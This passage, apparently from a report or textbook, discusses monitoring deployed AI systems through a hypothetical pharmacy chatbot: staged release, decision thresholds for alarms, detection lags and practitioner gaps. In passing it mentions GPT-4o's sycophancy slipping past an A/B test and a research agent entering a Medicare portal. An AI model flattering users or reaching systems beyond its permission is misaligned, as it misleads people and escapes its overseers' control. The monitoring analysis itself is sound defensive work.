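Dangerous doses are much rarer than the event in Uber's test, which happens in 70% of sessions. With 1% of customers on the new version, it would handle 100 dose conversations a week. Even if it doubled the rate of dangerous answers, it would give one only every two or three weeks. The first stages limit how many people a bad version can hurt, but they can't show that it is safe. To show that, the chain would have to keep 50% of customers on the new version for several weeks, or have pharmacists read far more of its answers.

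Staged release also detects only harms that affect the measures used to compare the groups, which is why an A/B test missed GPT-4o's sycophancy. It can't be used for a research agent like the one that entered the Medicare portal, because that kind of agent has no customers to divide into groups.

### When to act on an alarm

Suppose an alarm has a probability $p$ of being right. If it is right, acting avoids harm worth $B$. If it is wrong, acting costs $C$. The chain should act when the expected harm avoided exceeds the expected cost of acting wrongly:

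$$pB > (1-p)C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{C}{B + C}$$

The share of past alarms that turned out to be right gives a starting value for $p$. The threshold depends on the step, as the invented figures below show. They measure everything in dangerous answers, so a cost of 2 is one the chain considers as bad as two dangerous answers. They also assume that a real fault adds 20 dangerous answers a week and would take five weeks to repair.

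| Step | Harm avoided if the alarm is right | Cost if it is wrong | Act if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have pharmacists check 200 recent answers | 4 | 0.1 | 2% |
| Return to the previous version for a week | 20 | 2 | 9% |
| Withdraw dose advice for good | 100 | 150 | 60% |

If the probability of extra harm from the new version is 30%, the chain should check the answers and go back to the previous version, but not withdraw the advice. A fairly low probability is enough to justify going back because the chain can undo it. If the alarm was false, customers lose the new version for only a week, whereas customers who lose dose advice for good may guess their doses for years. Even at 70%, a week on the previous version may be the better first step, since it stops the extra harm while pharmacists find out more. The drawback is that customers' use no longer produces evidence about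 the new version, although late complaints will still come in and staff can put stored questions to it again.

Economists have an argument for the opposite conclusion, that officials who are unsure should do less. William Brainard made it in *Uncertainty and the Effectiveness of Policy* (1967). If a policy's effect is uncertain, a bigger dose of it also makes the outcome more uncertain. When overshooting is as bad as undershooting, the best response is the full one multiplied by

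$$\frac{1}{1 + v^2}$$

where $v$ is the standard deviation of the effect divided by its average. With $v$ at one half, officials should do 80% of what they would do if they were sure, and with $v$ at one, only half. Orphanides's work on badly measured output gaps leads to similar advice for a different reason.

Brainard's argument would apply if the pharmacy chain were adjusting a filter that blocks doubtful dose answers. The chain could make the filter too strict and withhold good advice, or too loose and let bad advice through. It could change the setting a little each week and observe the results, so a partial adjustment makes sense.

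It applies much less to returning to the previous version. The chain has already run that version, so it knows fairly well what to expect, and a week's inconvenience is much less bad than 20 dangerous answers. The calculation already accounts for poor data, since an alarm based on them has a lower $p$. Caution isn't always right in monetary policy either. *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters* (Ulf Söderström, 2002) showed that a stronger response can be better if a central bank doesn't know how persistent inflation is. A harm that might be growing is a similar case.

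### A lag budget for the pharmacy

The chain can add up the expected delays to see how much each step contributes. Suppose it relies only on complaints, and a new version released to everyone at once doubles the dangerous answers from 20 to 40 a week.

- **Reporting:** customers report one dangerous answer in ten, and complaints take ten days to arrive. Complaints rise from two to four a week.
- **Detection:** a CUSUM that allows one false alarm in ten years needs about 43 more days to accumulate enough evidence. (The first-order formula gives 57, too high for a change this slow.)
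- **Review:** the alarm joins the queue of a team that can close 25 cases a week and receives 24, so it waits a week on average.
- **Decision:** managers take five days.

The total is 65 days, during which the chatbot gives about 186 dangerous answers beyond its usual number. The table shows what three improvements would save.

| Change | Reporting | Further wait for the alarm | Review | Decision | Total | Days saved |
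|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 43 | 7 | 5 | 65 | – |
| Double the reporting share | 10 | 25 | 7 | 5 | 47 | 18 |
| Halve the reporting delay | 5 | 43 | 7 | 5 | 60 | 5 |
| Double the reviewers | 10 | 43 | 0.3 | 5 | 58 | 7 |

Doubling the reporting share saves the most time here because complaints are scarce. In a chain 20 times as large, the CUSUM would need only three or four days once complaints began to arrive. Doubling the reporting share would then save less than two days, while halving the reporting delay would still save five. Extra reviewers save a week only because the team is almost fully busy. If it received 15 cases a week instead of 24, doubling the team would save about half a day.

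The improvements can also interfere with each other. If the team has to read every complaint as well as the alarms, doubling the reporting share would add four cases a week after the fault begins. The team would then receive 28 cases a week but could close only 25, so the backlog would grow for as long as the fault lasted.

The pharmacy chain could do better than all three options by having pharmacists read the judge's flags every day. They would confirm about 18 dangerous answers in a normal week and 36 a week after the change, without waiting for customers to complain. A CUSUM on those confirmed cases would raise the alarm after about seven days instead of 53. Pharmacists would have to read 120 to 140 flags a week, which takes 10 to 12 hours at five minutes each. These estimates depend on the judge catching 90% of dangerous answers, so the chain would have to keep planting test cases to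 check that it does.

### What practitioners say is missing

Many organisations would struggle to fill in such a budget. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collects problems from three workshops and 87 papers. It came out as NIST AI 800-4 on 9 March 2026, according to NIST's *New Report*.

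Practitioners told Rao and colleagues that they had no trusted standards for monitoring methods and no agreed way to set a baseline or decide how large a departure from it should prompt action. Verified outcomes to check a system against were often late, expensive or unavailable. Logs were scattered across different parts of a system, which makes it hard to reconstruct what happened. Participants also disagreed or were unsure about who should monitor and how often, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Another said it was unclear what the plan was after someone detected an anomaly. A decision rule written in advance would deal with that last problem and takes very little effort to write.

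The report collects views, mostly from the spring of 2025, and doesn't measure how common each problem is. Some organisations may have solved problems that others raised. But the list suggests that much of the lag comes from ordinary gaps in record-keeping and responsibility, which better statistics alone won't close.

Privacy is a harder constraint because it can conflict with the record format above. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details in incident reports could help outsiders identify a user, even if the report contains no name. The pharmacy's record would link dates to questions about medicines. A company could publish only summaries of how people use a system, or keep the detailed monitoring internal, with other safeguards. The pharmacy could let a few pharmacists read the flagged conversations with names removed, and give everyone else only the counts.

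Summaries can hide rare harms, though. Google added random noise to its COVID-19 search data to protect people's privacy, and where searches were few, the noise obscured them. McDonald and colleagues could use the data for an average of only 105 of their 306 regions. Twenty dangerous answers among 10,000 could disappear in the same way, so somebody needs access to the individual cases.

False alarms waste reviewers' time and eventually make them trust the monitor less. At the public health group that Joshi and colleagues studied, reviewers who saw few alerts couldn't tell whether the day was quiet or someone had set the thresholds wrongly. Planted cases would help them tell, because if the monitor catches those cases but flags little else, the day is probably quiet. Switching from alerts to a ranked list explains only part of the group's gain in speed. Compared with a bare list, reviewers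 worked five times as fast with an interface that let them filter the list and see each data point next to related ones. The pharmacy could similarly show its reviewer the whole conversation, the chatbot's version and any similar complaints next to each flag.
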